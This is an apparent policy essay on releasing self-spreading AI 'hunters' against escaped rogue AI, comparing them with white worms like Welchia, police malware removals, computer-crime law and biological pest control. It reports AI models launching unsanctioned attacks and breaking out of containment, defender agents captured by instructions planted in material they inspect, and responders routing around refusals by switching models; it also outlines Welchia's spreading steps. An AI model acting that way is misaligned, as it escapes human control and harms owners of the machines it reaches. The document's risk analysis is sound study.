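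A hunter would probably need freedom to choose its methods. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events in the attack on its servers. If a person spent 30 seconds approving each of that many actions by a hunter, the work would take about 142 hours, or almost six days around the clock. A second AI could check the actions faster, but Vermeer warns that guardrails of this kind might restrict a hunter too much for it to compete.

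Limiting where a hunter may go and how long it may run would slow it down less than checking every action. People could approve a list of machines and an end time, then let the hunter decide how to proceed. These limits are much easier to enforce if the hunter's model stays in a data center and works on other machines remotely, because its owner can cut the connection. A self-spreading hunter, however, is designed to keep itself running on hardware that its owner does not control.

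The remote arrangement fails if the connection is lost. A rogue AI that took over a machine might block outside traffic, and an internet shutdown would have the same effect. A hunter that had to work without a connection would need to carry its model with it and continue without further instructions.

### Evidence that control is already difficult

People don't yet have reliable control over the models that a hunter might use. In September, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks tamper with software or services that the target relies on. The same model later compromised Zero Energy in every completed run, so in this case greater skill came with more unsanctioned behavior, though one comparison within one company's models does not show that the two always go together.

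The institute has also had trouble containing models during its own tests, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations", according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026). A government releasing a hunter in a crisis would probably have less time to prepare than the institute did, and the hunter would have access to real networks from the start.

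Researchers who study autonomous cyberweapons worry about the same thing. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Kraprayoon et al., 2026) considers the possibility that operators would lose control of such agents for a sustained period. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) warns that nations will inevitably develop such agents and could lose control of them. Yet one of its remedies is defensive AI, which makes sense only if a defensive system can work with less independence than the weapons it opposes.

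A defender can also do damage while pursuing the goal its owner gave it. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when the evidence is ambiguous, an autonomous defender may disable the services it is supposed to protect. The paper treats accurate detection and reliable response as separate properties, so a hunter that recognizes rogue copies very accurately might still respond badly when it finds one.

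### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

Making AI models more cautious to keep them under control can also make them useless to defenders. Hugging Face found this when it tried to analyze the July attack with US models. It had to submit large amounts of real attack code, and the models' safety systems blocked the requests. One of the models was Anthropic's Mythos, according to Bomey and Sabin. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". When it published its account, it did not know which model was behind the attack, but the attacking agents were clearly not restricted in this way.

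The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines. The model helped it reconstruct the attack in hours, when the work would usually have taken days. The switch also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. The safeguards did not stop the defense, but they might have if no capable open-weight model had been available.

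Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards. Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer at Noma Security, drew the narrower lesson in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading AI company offered legitimate responders a verified way around the restrictions. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI now has a program that gives approved security users a less restricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra and continues to monitor them. The program replaces some limits on requests with vetting of users. If the program works well, part of the conflict between control and effectiveness came from crude safeguards that companies can improve.

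This solution suits a security team at a known company better than it suits a self-spreading hunter. If a hunter carried approved access onto strangers' machines, the people or AIs controlling those machines might steal that access.

### Defenders captured by their targets

Besides stealing a hunter's access, a rogue AI might be able to turn the hunter against its own users. "Friendly Fire", by Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a US policy research organization, showed that the material a defensive AI agent inspects can have this effect. The risk is serious for hunters because most of their job is inspecting material that an adversary may have prepared.

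The institute advises against using any agent that takes in untrusted material and can also run arbitrary code or reach critical systems, a combination that a hunter needs. The institute does not think human approval would solve the problem, because people who must approve many actions quickly tend to stop checking them properly. It also believes that developers cannot fix the weakness within the models themselves. That conclusion is broader than a single demonstration can support, but nobody planning a hunter should assume that a fix will arrive in time.

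Hugging Face's experience suggests that some defensive uses are less dangerous than others. Its agents read the log of a real attack, and the company reported no sign that the log had compromised them. But an agent that analyzes logs needs fewer powers than one that removes programs from machines, so it can do less harm if it is taken over.

A defender with very little independence can still be captured, so capture is a different problem from the one in the original argument, where a hunter's independence causes the loss of control. A more obedient defender might even be easier to capture if it also obeyed instructions planted by its target. Keeping a defender simple therefore does not guarantee control. Restricting what it can do on each machine would at least limit the damage, but a hunter that must overpower a rogue AI cannot be restricted very far.

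### Modest and far stronger escaped populations

Suppose the escaped population consists of small open-weight models, or agents made of text files, running mostly on rented or neglected servers. Hosting companies and model providers could then shut many of them down, so it is mostly false that only an equally capable intruder can remove them. Defenders would not need to be independent either, because they can have better models and more computing power while running on hardware that their owners control. Some neglected machines would remain out of reach, but a small population left on them might not justify releasing anything that spreads.

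Even a stationary hunter is hard to control, because current models already take unsanctioned actions and their targets may be able to capture them. It could still become a rogue AI, since the skills it uses to break into other systems could also let it break out of its own, as OpenAI's agents did in July. But its owner has a good chance of stopping it by switching off the hardware if someone notices before it copies itself elsewhere.

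Vermeer has in mind a far stronger rogue AI. It might be built into important systems and able to survive without people to maintain its hardware. Owners might no longer control their machines, and some of the data centers meant for the hunters might already be running the rogue AI. Remote connections would be unreliable, so hunters would have to carry their own models and act alone. It is plausible that only a comparably capable and independent hunter could succeed against it.

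It is less certain that nobody could control such a hunter. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, are hopeful because even a superintelligence would be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. A safeguard based on those limits might restrain a hunter however intelligent it was. But no one has demonstrated such a safeguard on a program spreading through other people's machines, and a government facing a rogue AI would have little time to develop one.

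## Programs released or sent to remove malicious software

No one has released an AI system to hunt another one, but people have released self-copying programs to remove malicious software. The best known is Welchia, also called Nachi, a worm released in August 2003. Its task of deleting one known file was far simpler than hunting an AI, but as an AI defender would, it had to enter machines without their owners' help, avoid harming them, and stop when its work was done. Police forces have since removed malicious software from people's computers without releasing self-copying programs.

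### Welchia and Blaster

On July 16, 2003, Microsoft announced a flaw in Windows that let outsiders run programs on a computer over a network. It also published a patch to repair the flaw, but many computer owners did not install it. On August 11, a worm called Blaster began to spread through the flaw. It caused many computers to restart repeatedly, and its author had programmed it to attack Microsoft's update site. The Welchia worm appeared a week later.

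Griffith (2004), in *Nachi to the Rescue?*, traced how Welchia worked:

1. An infected computer sent pings, short messages that ask whether a machine is there, to tens of thousands of addresses in turn.
2. When a machine answered, Welchia attacked it through Blaster's flaw or through a second one in Microsoft's web server software.
3. The victim fetched a copy of the worm from its attacker and installed it under names that looked like ordinary Windows services.
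4. The new copy stopped any program called "msblast" and deleted Blaster's file.
5. If Microsoft's patch was missing, the copy tried to download and install it.
6. The copy checked the computer's clock. If 2004 had arrived, it removed itself, and otherwise it began sending pings of its own.

Welchia's repairs were incomplete. It removed only the original Blaster, not its variants. It could patch only English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean versions of Windows, so on a German computer it would remove Blaster without fixing the flaw Blaster had used. It also didn't patch the web server flaw that it used to spread.

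The motives of Welchia's author are unclear. Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White worms don't work*, doubt that they were benevolent, because Welchia opened a back door on the machines it infected. They think the author had Welchia install the patch to keep rivals out, and remove Blaster because it made machines unstable. Griffith describes the open port only as how Welchia spread, which is consistent with either good or bad motives.

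It is also unclear how much Welchia reduced Blaster. Blaster's activity began to fall within about eight hours of the outbreak and leveled off after about four days, before Welchia appeared. Most of the early decline therefore came from owners repairing or disconnecting their machines and network operators blocking the worm's traffic.

### The networks Welchia disrupted

Welchia, a worm built to remove the Blaster worm, brought web access on 50,000 US Navy PCs close to a standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). The Navy had kept Blaster out of its intranet because its antivirus software recognized that worm, but the software did not recognize Welchia. The Navy had been testing Microsoft's patch and was about to install it.

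The worm also disrupted other organizations. Air Canada passengers in Vancouver had to check in manually, according to CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl*, and in Kentucky the worm interfered with state computers that handled Medicaid, food stamps and child support. Poulsen (2003), in *Nachi worm infected Diebold ATMs*, reported that Welchia had infected cash machines at two financial institutions, the first confirmed case of malicious code doing so. The cash machines began scanning for others to infect, and the banks' security systems cut them off.

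In September, the State Department's system for checking visa applicants against terrorist and criminal records went down for several hours. The government could not issue visas during that time, according to CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System*. Accounts differ on whether the worm had reached the system. InternetNews' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* cites a spokesperson who said staff had detected it there. IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus* cites a spokeswoman who denied this and said the department had taken the system offline as a precaution.

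Much of the disruption came from Welchia's search for computers to infect. Weaver and Ellis explain that Blaster scanned slowly, using ordinary connections, but Welchia's faulty scanner flooded local networks with pings. Another cause, according to Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms*, was that many PCs on the same network downloaded the patch at once. A Symantec director quoted in Naraine's *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* (2003) said the congestion also kept administrators from cleaning up Blaster.

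In *What I learned about managing worm outbreaks… 14 years ago*, Riden (2017) recalls that Welchia needed fewer infected machines than Blaster to crash his network, but that Welchia's later outbreaks were much less disruptive than the first Blaster infection. By then he had patched most of his desktops and written scripts that removed the worm automatically.

Welchia would have done much less damage if it had scanned more slowly, so it is not evidence that every white worm must clog networks. But an ordinary programming fault is harder to fix in a program that spreads. A company can withdraw a faulty update, but Welchia's author had no easy way to correct copies already running on other people's machines.

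### The end of Welchia and the persistence of Blaster

The expiry date seems to have worked. Van Dussen (2004), a network operator, estimated in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* that people had cleaned only 20–30% of the infected machines. The others apparently lost the worm when they restarted after January 1, 2004, and traffic returned to normal. Lewinski (2004), another operator, had seen Welchia make up about half of the traffic flows arriving at his network. By mid-January, pings there had fallen to their earlier level. These are only two operators' observations, but Riden also remembers outbreaks continuing until January 1.

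The date ended one release, but a successor soon appeared. It spread through four flaws instead of two and deleted files left by another worm, MyDoom, according to DShield's *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML*.

Blaster lasted much longer. Naraine (2005) reported in *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* that Microsoft's free removal tool was still deleting 500 to 800 copies a day in December 2005. One Microsoft manager thought many of these were reinfections, which happened when people reinstalled Windows from an old disc and brought back the flaw. Another expected that some infected computers would never be repaired.

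Blaster was almost absent from computers with Windows XP's second major update, which turned on an improved firewall by default. Microsoft's changes therefore gave lasting protection to owners who installed them, whereas Welchia patched a machine only once and could not protect it if the patch was later lost. An escaped AI population might likewise return to machines that a defender had cleaned if nobody maintained them afterwards.

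### Programs that entered household devices

By the 2010s, many of the internet's neglected machines were household devices such as routers, cameras and video recorders. Many of them accepted remote logins through Telnet, an old protocol, with a factory password the owner had never changed. Criminals gathered such devices into botnets, networks of hijacked machines controlled by one operator. In 2016, a botnet called Mirai used them to flood websites with traffic. At least three programs entered the same kinds of device, apparently to keep criminals out or make the devices useless to them.

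Linux.Wifatch became widely known in October 2015, when Symantec published an analysis of it. Wifatch logged in to devices using weak passwords, removed malicious software that it recognized and shut down Telnet. Anyone who then tried to log in saw a message advising them to change the password and update the device. Symantec estimated that Wifatch had reached tens of thousands of devices and saw no malicious use in months of monitoring.

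Wifatch also contained back doors for its anonymous creators, who called themselves the White Team. The program obeyed only commands that carried their cryptographic signature, so an outsider could not easily take it over, but device owners still had to trust people they had never heard of. Resetting a device removed Wifatch but left the weak password in place, so Wifatch or more harmful software could infect the device again.

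Hajime was harder to interpret. Edwards and Profetis (2016) discovered it spreading through default Telnet passwords in October 2016. It had no central server, so infected devices passed settings and updates to one another. In *Vigilante botnet infects IoT devices before blackhats can hijack them*, Goodin put its size at 10,000 devices or more and noted that this design made it harder for internet companies to shut down.

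Symantec found that Hajime blocked several of the network ports that Mirai used to get in. Hajime regularly displayed a message in which its author claimed to be a "white hat", a hacker with good intentions. Researchers did not see it attack websites as Mirai had. But Radware, a security company, warned that Hajime's author could quickly give it new functions, so whether it stayed harmless depended on one unknown person. According to Radware's *Hajime*, the program spread worldwide, and Vietnam, Brazil, Iran and Turkey were among the most affected countries.

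The most detailed study is *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime* (Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, 2019). The researchers began measuring the botnet in December 2016. Hajime coordinated through the public directory of the file-sharing system BitTorrent, and the team searched that directory for infected devices every 16 minutes for four months. They also contacted the devices and collected more than 10.5 million distinct cryptographic keys. There were probably far fewer devices than keys, because a device that restarted and caught Hajime again could appear under a new key.

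Hajime persisted throughout the study. Restarting a device cleared it from memory, but the device could be infected again. Although Hajime kept Mirai out, its author kept adding new ways for it to break into devices, and Herwig and colleagues found that these could enlarge the botnet quickly. Hajime had no central server that could be seized to stop it, and its author had not said when it would end.

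BrickerBot, which Radware described in April 2017, disabled people's insecure devices to protect the rest of the internet. It logged in with default passwords, overwrote each device's storage and cut its connection. Some devices needed new software, and others were beyond repair. BrickerBot's author, who used the name Janit0r, presented this as a way to remove insecure devices before criminals could use them. In July 2017, he claimed responsibility for an attack that disabled more than 60,000 modems in India and left customers without internet access.

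That December, Janit0r announced his retirement and claimed to have disabled more than 10 million devices, a figure nobody has confirmed. BrickerBot attacked from other machines and did not need to copy itself into its victims, so he could end the attacks by shutting it down. Shutting it down did not repair the devices it had already disabled.

None of the three ended the problem, and new versions of Mirai kept appearing. It is hard to say how much worse the botnets would have been without them, because there was no comparable internet to use as a control. Wifatch did device owners little visible harm, Hajime left them relying on a stranger not to misuse their devices, and BrickerBot destroyed their devices. All three entered without permission, so owners could not choose Wifatch over BrickerBot.

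### The debate over good viruses and worms

Researchers had identified most of these problems years earlier. Bontchev, in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (1994), sorted into twelve objections the reasons that members of an online forum had given for disliking the idea of a beneficial virus. Six were technical:

- **Control.** The author cannot predict or limit where the virus goes, or test it on every system that it might reach.
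- **Recognition.** Antivirus programs must tell good viruses from bad ones, and a false alarm can cost as much as a real infection.
- **Resources.** Every copy takes up storage, memory and processing time.
- **Bugs.** The author of a faulty virus has to find and replace every copy.
- **Compatibility.** Altering a program can stop it from working, while pausing to ask for permission could interrupt something urgent, such as a hospital computer.
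- **Effectiveness.** A program that does not copy itself could do the same job with less risk.

The other six concerned law, ethics and psychology. They included changing people's data without permission, giving criminals a program they could use to carry harmful code, and giving virus writers an excuse. Bontchev judged that existing viruses built to remove other viruses failed on ten of the twelve counts. Welchia later had several of these problems, especially with control, resources and bugs.

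But Bontchev did not think self-copying was always wrong. He proposed a program that would enter a machine only after the owner sent it a signed invitation. It would prove its identity, leave other programs alone, and obey signed orders to update or terminate. His best existing example was antivirus software that copied its latest version to each PC as it joined a company's network. Users who refused lost access to the network. He conceded that most people would not call this software a virus.

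Aitel (2005), in *Nematodes*, defended a bolder version that used controlled worms, named after the tiny animals that farmers and gardeners release against pests. He argued that large organizations do not know what is on their own networks. A central scanner's results are out of date as soon as it finishes, and it cannot easily scan separate parts of the network or find laptops that come and go. A worm could search from every machine it reached.

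Aitel proposed two ways to keep such a worm inside its owner's network. Before attacking a machine, the worm could check with a server whether that address was an approved target, and an approval would act as a "nematoken". Or it could carry a "whitegraph", a map of which networks it may attack from which others. A list of approved addresses would not be enough, because many organizations use the same private addresses internally.

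He acknowledged that worms are hard to write, target and control, and that they use a lot of bandwidth. His early prototype could turn an attack program into a worm in under five minutes, but at that stage the worm only copied itself.

Weaver and Ellis replied that an organization able to set up Aitel's controls could instead install patch-management software, which applies repairs sent by an administrator. This software reaches only the machines where it is installed, and it can work faster than a worm because it does not need to search for targets. They also doubted that a whitegraph would always contain the worm. A laptop might carry the worm into another organization that used the same private addresses, and the worm would then spread from machine to machine there.

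In their simulation, a white worm facing a rival with a head start protected less than 3% of vulnerable machines in the median run. The malicious worm spread among 300,000 vulnerable machines, with each copy trying 200 addresses a second out of about 4.3 billion. The white worm was equally fast but started from one machine, once its rival had infected 0.01% of them, or 30 machines.

Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same result. While most machines are still uninfected, both worms grow at the same rate, so the ratio stays at about 30 to 1 and the white worm gets roughly one machine in 31. Each copy finds a new victim about every 70 seconds (4.3 billion addresses, divided by 200 tries a second and 300,000 vulnerable machines). The malicious worm therefore doubles about every 50 seconds and reaches 30 machines in only about four minutes. Even a white worm released at the same moment would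 save only half of the vulnerable machines.

Releasing a white worm that quickly would require an automatic trigger. But the best detectors of the time raised a false alarm about once a day, according to Weaver and Ellis, so an automatic system might often release a white worm when there was no malicious worm to remove.

A white worm can remove an established intruder without winning this race, but it must still get into the machine. Intruders commonly repair the flaw they used, and sometimes others. Weaver and Ellis list three cases in which a white worm could still get in: its author knows another flaw, the first worm has a flaw of its own, or the first worm's author does not care about its being displaced. The first case is more likely with AI-driven worms, since they find their own attacks, but an escaped AI could find and close those flaws first.

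Schneier's *Benevolent Worms* makes a more general objection. Good software distribution lets people choose what to install, adapts to each machine, is easy to stop or undo, and makes it easy to know what has been installed where. Each of these features makes a worm worse at spreading. An AI defender would face the same conflict, because every check for consent or compatibility would give the escaped population more time to grow.

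The critics have the better case where somebody manages the machines. Aitel was right that organizations overlook some of their computers, but an organization can refuse to connect any machine that lacks its patch-management software. Nobody can impose that rule on the whole internet. Weaver and Ellis also admit that patch management cannot reliably recover a machine once an intruder has disabled its defenses. Their alternative therefore does little for unmanaged or compromised machines, which would be the main reason to release a self-spreading defender, although a white worm would not reliably recover the compromised ones either.

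### Removals by police

Police have also reached neglected machines through the servers that give malicious software its orders. Much malicious software regularly contacts such a server, and whoever controls the server can order the software to stop. Because the infected machines make the connection, the police do not have to spread a program of their own.

Emotet was a botnet that criminals used to install other malicious software, including ransomware. In January 2021, police in several countries seized its servers. According to the US Justice Department, about 1.6 million computers worldwide appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and January 2021. The police replaced the malware on the servers with their own file, which infected computers downloaded as a routine Emotet update. The file cut the criminals off from those computers.

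The file also contained an uninstaller, which ran on April 25, 2021. The delay gave investigators time to collect evidence and notify victims. Researchers at the security company Malwarebytes found that the uninstaller removed the entries that made Emotet start with Windows and then closed the program. It did not remove other malicious software that Emotet had already brought in, so a computer cleared of Emotet could still be infected. Emotet returned that November, after criminals rebuilt it using another botnet.

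The malware PlugX had a built-in command for deleting itself. According to the US Justice Department, hackers working for the Chinese government had used one version of PlugX to steal information. That version could spread on USB drives. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia took over an internet address that infected machines were still contacting for commands. Sekoia worked out how to send the deletion command and shared the method with French police, who worked with the FBI.

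The FBI tested the command to check that it removed PlugX without affecting a computer's legitimate functions or collecting its contents. In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The command could not reach offline machines, and it did not clean infected USB drives, which could start the infection again.

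These removals avoided many of Welchia's problems. The police did not need to scan the internet, and the request from each machine helped to identify it as infected. They could also stop sending the command if something went wrong. But the method works only when the target accepts commands through a channel that someone else can capture. Hajime and the Toronto researchers' AI-driven worm had no central server, and the police would have none to seize if an escaped AI population were built the same way.

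### The law on altering other people's machines

Sending a program to fix a stranger's computer can be illegal even when the sender means well. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a protected computer without authorization by sending a program. The law defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, which is broad enough to cover Welchia's flood of pings, and probably an unwanted patch that stopped something from working. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also prohibits unauthorized acts that impair a computer, and many other countries have similar laws.

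The US law makes an exception for lawfully authorized work by law enforcement. To remove PlugX, the FBI obtained nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania between August 2024 and January 2025. Federal judges can normally authorize searches only in their own districts, but a 2016 change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure allows one warrant to cover hacked computers in five or more districts. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to notify the computers' owners, and the FBI did so through the owners' internet providers. The rule covers searches and seizures, so using it to delete malware depends on judges accepting that deletion counts as a search or seizure.

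When a warrant covers a known program and a tested command, the judge knows what actions they are approving. An AI defender that chose its own methods on each machine would be much harder to describe in advance, so the judge might be able to approve its targets and time limit but not the actions it would take.

A US warrant also does not authorize the FBI to alter computers in other countries. In the Emotet operation, foreign police replaced the file on servers in their own jurisdictions, and American computers then downloaded the replacement. This solved the problem of access to the servers, but one country's police still changed computers in many others.

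The Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, lets investigators in one member country access stored data in another without the other government's permission if the data are public, or if someone with lawful authority to disclose them consents. It does not give investigators a general right to delete software there. Weaver and Ellis warn that even a white worm approved by one government would be subject to the laws of every country it entered, and that a country that suffered serious damage might treat the worm as an act of war.

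Sekoia tried to respect national borders by letting each government decide whether to clean the machines infected with PlugX on its territory. Over six months, it had seen connections from about 2.5 million internet addresses in more than 170 countries, although one machine can use several addresses. Only ten countries went ahead with the clean-up, which sent removal commands to about 5,500 addresses. Many governments lacked a clear legal basis for taking part, even though PlugX was plainly malicious and the removal command already existed. Governments that wanted to use an AI defender against an escaped AI population would need to settle the legal permissions before an emergency.

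## Specificity, or attacking only the target

Specificity is how far a defender or control organism confines its attack to the intended target. It depends on which non-targets the attacker harms and how badly. For example, an insect that eats only thistles can still ruin a rare thistle. Welchia recognized Blaster by its file name, and the command that deleted PlugX worked only where PlugX was running. A defender hunting an escaped AI population would have a harder job, because a rogue AI can look very much like the lawful AI agents around it.

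### Host range in the laboratory and in the field

A control organism's host range is the set of species it attacks, and researchers measure it in two ways. The physiological host range is the set of species on which the organism can develop in the laboratory, according to *Hidden Host Mortality from an Introduced Parasitoid*. The ecological host range is the subset that it uses in the field.

The field range is usually much narrower, as Landcare Research's *New insights into predicting non-target impacts* explains for insects that feed on weeds. A caged insect may accept a plant that it would pass over outdoors. In Hawaii, a wasp introduced against fruit flies attacked 54% of the larvae of a useful gall fly in small cages, but fewer than 1% in large cages and in the field, according to Louda, Pemberton and colleagues (2003), in *Nontarget Effects—The Achilles’ Heel of Biological Control?*

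Regulators who rely on cage tests alone may therefore turn down safe organisms. South Africa avoided this when researchers proposed releasing three leaf beetles against invasive nightshades. All three could develop on eggplant in the laboratory, but they were approved partly because none was a pest of eggplant in its home region. One of the beetles now heavily damages its target weed. The only recorded attack on eggplant was in one private patch, according to *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019). *Successes We May Not Have Had*, by Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues, looked back at five insects that had controlled weeds in the United States and concluded that regulators would probably approve none of them today.

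Laboratory tests are still informative. New Zealand released two related wasps against weevils that damage pasture and alfalfa. In later laboratory tests, one wasp attacked 12 of the 13 weevil species it was exposed to, and the other attacked 7 of 30. In the field, the first attacked 16 of 48 species and the second only 3. The tests overstated the share of species each wasp would attack in the field but correctly identified the safer wasp.

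### Attack and harm

A beetle can eat a few of a plant's leaves without reducing the plant population. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, separate attack from harm with a five-step scale. "Minimal" means occasional feeding, and "minor" means damage from which the plants recover. They count only the top three steps as significant, starting with "moderate", where the damage reduces reproduction or numbers across a plant population. "Massive" harm includes rapid decline and the loss of species.

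Hinz and colleagues instead sort attacks by how long they can last:

- **Collateral damage** happens when a control organism has eaten most of its target and feeds on whatever grows nearby. It cannot breed on these unrelated plants, so the damage stops within days or weeks.
- **Spillover** affects relatives of the target. The organism may breed on them, but it cannot keep a population going there without the target.
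- **Sustained attack** continues whether or not the target is present, because the organism can live on the non-target indefinitely.

A weevil released in Canada in 1997 to control houndstongue, a European weed, is a typical case of spillover. The weevil also attacked a native relative of the weed, but these attacks died out at sites without houndstongue. Population models indicated that the weevil was causing only houndstongue to decline.

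### The record of past releases

By 2008, people had deliberately released 457 species to control weeds. Hinz and colleagues found records of 60 of them (13.1%) attacking native or useful plants in the field. The share was 18.2% for species first released before 1961 and 9.9% for those first released after 1990. That decline is just short of statistical significance, but the decline per release, from 14.8% to 5.3%, is clearly significant.

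Sustained attacks made up about a third of the cases. Only two organisms, both thistle weevils, seemed able to reduce whole populations of a non-target plant. Suckling and Sforza reached a similar result with a slightly different list of 512 organisms. Of these, 469 had no recorded effect on non-target plants, 39 had minimal or minor effects, and four (0.8%) harmed plant populations.

These figures are low partly because most programs never checked for non-target damage after release. Hinz and colleagues searched theses and unpublished reports and asked researchers directly, and they found more attackers in a shorter list than Suckling and Sforza had. The 512 organisms also include some that died out after release and so had little chance to harm anything. About 36% failed to establish in New Zealand. If the same share failed worldwide, the four harmful organisms would be 1.2% of those that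 survived.

That is still a small share. Suckling and Sforza argue that somebody would probably have noticed if many other plant populations had collapsed. Their argument is more convincing for conspicuous plants than for obscure ones. On present evidence, most specialized organisms that researchers tested before release have done little harm to non-targets.

Testing seems to deserve some of the credit. About half of the attacks that Hinz and colleagues studied were predictable from information available before release. Of the 62 that were not, 58 were on plants that nobody had tested. Testers had cleared the plant in the other four cases, and none of those attacks did significant damage.

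A control organism that spreads by itself will meet plants that nobody considered before its release. Of the 457 species, 67 reached other countries naturally or by accident, and 14 of these (21%) attacked non-targets, compared with 13% for all releases. However, eight of the 14 had also attacked non-targets where people first released them.

The evidence is thinner for organisms released against insects. Researchers long worried that insects released against weeds might eat crops, but few worried about harm to native insects. Louda and colleagues cite a worldwide review of more than 5,000 releases, which found reports of non-target effects from 92 (1.7%) and of significant harm to non-target populations from 18. But the reviewers thought under-reporting was so common that up to 11% of releases might have had serious effects. That is roughly thirty times the share with documented significant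 harm, so the true figure is very uncertain.

Newer releases are more selective. Van Driesche and Hoddle (2016), in *Non-target effects of insect biocontrol agents and trends in host specificity*, examined 158 species of parasitoid, insects whose young develop in or on another insect and kill it. The share of introduced species that were specific to a single genus or species rose from 22% in 1985 to 1994 to 38% in 1995 to 2004 and 68% in 2005 to 2015. Better specificity should reduce harm, but Hajek, Hurley and colleagues (2016), in *Exotic biological control agents*, acknowledge that there has been little monitoring to confirm it.

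Temporary releases are not automatically safer than permanent ones. Growers sometimes release huge numbers of insects at once for a quick effect. *Using the egg parasitoid Anastatus bifasciatus* cites research showing that far more of these mass releases than permanent ones have harmed non-target populations, although some of the harm was local and brief. An owner who launched thousands of hunters at once to outnumber a rogue AI would take a similar risk.

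### The thistle weevil

The best-documented failure in weed control is the release of *Rhinocyllus conicus*, a European weevil that feeds on thistle seeds. Releases in the United States began in 1969, mainly to control musk thistle, a European weed that had spread across rangeland.

The weevil's attacks on other thistles were foreseeable. In Europe, it used 7 of 9 species in musk thistle's genus and 4 of 17 in *Cirsium*, a genus with more than 90 species native to North America. Researchers tested whether it could breed on two European *Cirsium* species, and it completed its development on both. They offered adults only one of the North American species as food and never tested whether the weevil could breed on it.

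The researchers expected no major harm because the weevil preferred musk thistle and did worse on *Cirsium*, and because native thistles grew only sparsely. Each of these reasons turned out to be weak. By 1993 the weevil had reached Nebraska prairie where no musk thistle grew, and it bred on native thistles there. In California, the weevils that emerged from some native species were larger than those from musk thistle's genus.

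One of the Nebraska plants was Platte thistle. Earlier experiments had shown that native insects limited its numbers by eating its seeds. By 1996 the weevil had cut seed production by a further 86%, and the number of plants in the study plots then fell sharply. A native fly that feeds in the same flower heads also declined. By 2001, researchers had found the weevil on 22 native *Cirsium* species. The US Department of Agriculture had stopped preapproving shipments of the weevil between states only the year before.

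The tests were limited, but the larger problem was that people in the 1960s cared about protecting crops, and some ranchers even considered damage to native thistles a bonus. The developers of an AI defender could make the same mistake if they tested whether it spares large companies' products but not whether it spares agents run by hobbyists and small charities.

The weevil also shows that a defender can prefer its target and still attack other things. Suppose a defender ranks the programs on each machine by how suspicious they look and removes the top one. It might do well on machines that hold a rogue AI, but on all the others it would remove something harmless. It needs a fixed standard of evidence, so that it can leave a machine without removing anything if no program meets the standard.

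### The fly released against the gypsy moth

*Compsilura concinnata* is a parasitoid fly whose larvae kill caterpillars from the inside. Between 1906 and 1986, people repeatedly released it in North America against 13 pests, including the gypsy moth, which strips forests of their leaves. Elkinton and Boettner report in *The Effects of Compsilura concinnata, an Introduced Generalist Tachinid, on Non-Target Species* that it attacks at least 180 species. The people who released it knew that it attacked many species and considered this an advantage, because the fly could live on other caterpillars and spread ahead of the gypsy moth.

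The fly depends on other caterpillars because it has three or four generations a year and gypsy moths have only one. Its later generations need caterpillars in late summer, when the large native silk moths are among the few still feeding.

Boettner, Elkinton and Boettner (2000), in *Effects of a biological control introduction on three nontarget native species*, measured the fly's effect on the cecropia moth. They placed 500 newly hatched caterpillars on trees in a Massachusetts forest, five to a tree, and none survived to become a pupa. To find the cause, they put out separate batches at each of the first three stages of growth, collected them after about a week and reared the survivors. The fly killed 13% of the caterpillars in the first stage, 27.5% in the second and 70% in the third. A caterpillar exposed to these risks in all three stages would have an 81% chance of dying from the fly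 (1 − 0.87 × 0.725 × 0.30).

The fly also killed about two-thirds of the promethea moth caterpillars that the team left out for six to eight days. It killed 36% of 50 wild caterpillars of the buck moth, which Massachusetts lists as threatened.

It is less certain that the fly made silk moths rare. Boettner and colleagues wrote only that it "may" have caused the reported declines. Elkinton and Boettner later called it the most likely cause, but the evidence that the moths declined is mostly collectors' recollections. Louda and colleagues list other possible causes, including habitat loss and insecticide spraying, and point out that cecropia moths had survived 95 years of attack.

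Crowding the caterpillars may also have exaggerated the danger in the experiment. In a follow-up with another silk moth, attack rates were lower with one caterpillar per tree than with five, although still very high. *Parasitism of Native Luna Moths* (2003) reports that the fly attacked up to 62% of luna moth caterpillars at a given stage in Virginia, yet silk moth populations there looked healthy. Wasps there were attacking many of the flies, which may have helped the moths.

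So the fly certainly kills many native moths and has probably reduced their populations. Its benefits are also doubtful, since the gypsy moth kept spreading. In a ten-year study of wild gypsy moth populations, the fly never killed more than 20% of the moths.

An AI company might want a defender that attacks a broad range of programs for the same reason. A defender that removed anything suspicious would be useful before any rogue AI appeared, and its owners could keep improving it in the meantime. But it would mostly act against programs that were not the target.

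### What would identify an AI as rogue

A weevil can recognize a thistle by its chemistry and shape, which are much the same wherever the plant grows. But an AI is rogue because of its relationship to the people responsible for it, so its files may be identical to those of a lawful copy.

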